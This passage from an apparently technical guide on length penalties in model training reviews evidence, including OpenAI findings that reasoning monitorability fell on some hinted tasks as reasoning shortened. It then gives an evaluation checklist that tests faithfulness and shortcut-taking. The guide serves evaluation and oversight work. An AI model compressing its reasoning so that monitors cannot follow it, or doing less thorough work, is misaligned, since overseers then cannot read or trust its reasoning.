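Simple counts can also mislead, because counts per answer, counts per token and comparisons at equal length can give different results. Arora and Zanette found that a model reconsidered its approach 19.1 times per MATH-500 answer on average before training and 6.4 times after, but shorter answers have less room for such moments. In the Qwen3-4B study, the word "wait" became less frequent per token during training, yet among short outputs to the hinted questions, the penalized model used it more often than the original did.

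OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect future models' reasoning to become harder to monitor, because they reward compression. This is a prediction rather than a measurement. OpenAI's researchers followed two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, and found no material decline in monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the model could do with less reasoning, including science questions with a hint to the answer, the reasoning got shorter and monitorability fell. These runs didn't isolate a length term, so we can't tell from them what caused the fall.

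### What this evidence leaves open for writing

The accuracy peak, the spelling and refactoring failures, and the faithfulness results all come from models trained to solve problems with checkable answers. The test on 100 chat prompts used a model trained only on mathematics. None of these experiments trained a generator to write prose under a length term or used a length band.

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) comes closer in subject. In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a story contains a flaw. They gave truncated outputs no reward and subtracted up to 0.5 from the reward in proportion to length. This worked well, but the output was reasoning followed by a yes or no. The researchers suspect the penalty would be hard to balance in long-form writing, which they didn't test.

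*LongWriter-Zero*'s human preference results don't isolate the effect of its length term either, so a trainer who needs to measure that effect has to train one generator with the term and another without it. Readers then compare the two generators' texts on the same prompts, with each pair shown in random order and without labels showing which generator wrote which text.

Readers comparing two outputs should first choose the one they prefer, then mark any passages they would cut and any place where something is missing. The share of words they would cut measures padding directly, which a win rate doesn't. With 100 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a real preference of 55% could easily go unnoticed. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points.

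### An acceptance checklist

1. **Control run.** Train a second generator with λ = 0 and the same data, loss, number of steps and output limit. Run both with at least two seeds, and don't count a difference smaller than the gap between seeds as an effect.

2. **Length.** Measure the share of outputs in the acceptable range for each type of request, and the share that finish, as well as the average length.

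3. **Curve.** Compare the generator with versions trained at two or more other weights or limits. If another version has better quality at the same length, choose that one.

4. **Preference.** Report both raw and length-controlled win rates against the control. If only the raw rate is above 50%, readers probably prefer the length and not the writing. If only the controlled rate is above 50%, the writing may have improved but the length doesn't suit the readers, or the generator may be writing stubs for hard prompts. Reading the shortest outputs will usually settle which.

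5. **Hard and unfamiliar prompts.** Score the hardest tenth of prompts separately, and include at least one kind of task that wasn't in the training data. A fall in either is a reason to weaken the term, even if the overall average is unchanged.

6. **Tedious work.** Include tasks that can't be done properly in a few words, such as proofreading a long text, returning a complete file after a small edit, or listing every item that meets a condition. Check completeness with a program where possible. If the generator takes shortcuts, test whether an explicit instruction to be thorough restores the full work.

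7. **Spread.** Sample each prompt at least 16 times. For checkable answers, compare the accuracy of single samples with mode accuracy. For stories, measure the share of poor outputs and how closely the stories for one prompt resemble each other.

8. **Reasoning and refusals.** If people or programs will monitor the reasoning, run a hint test and count mentions and admissions separately. Read a sample of outputs to make sure that the working is still in the reasoning, and check that refusals still explain themselves where users need an explanation.
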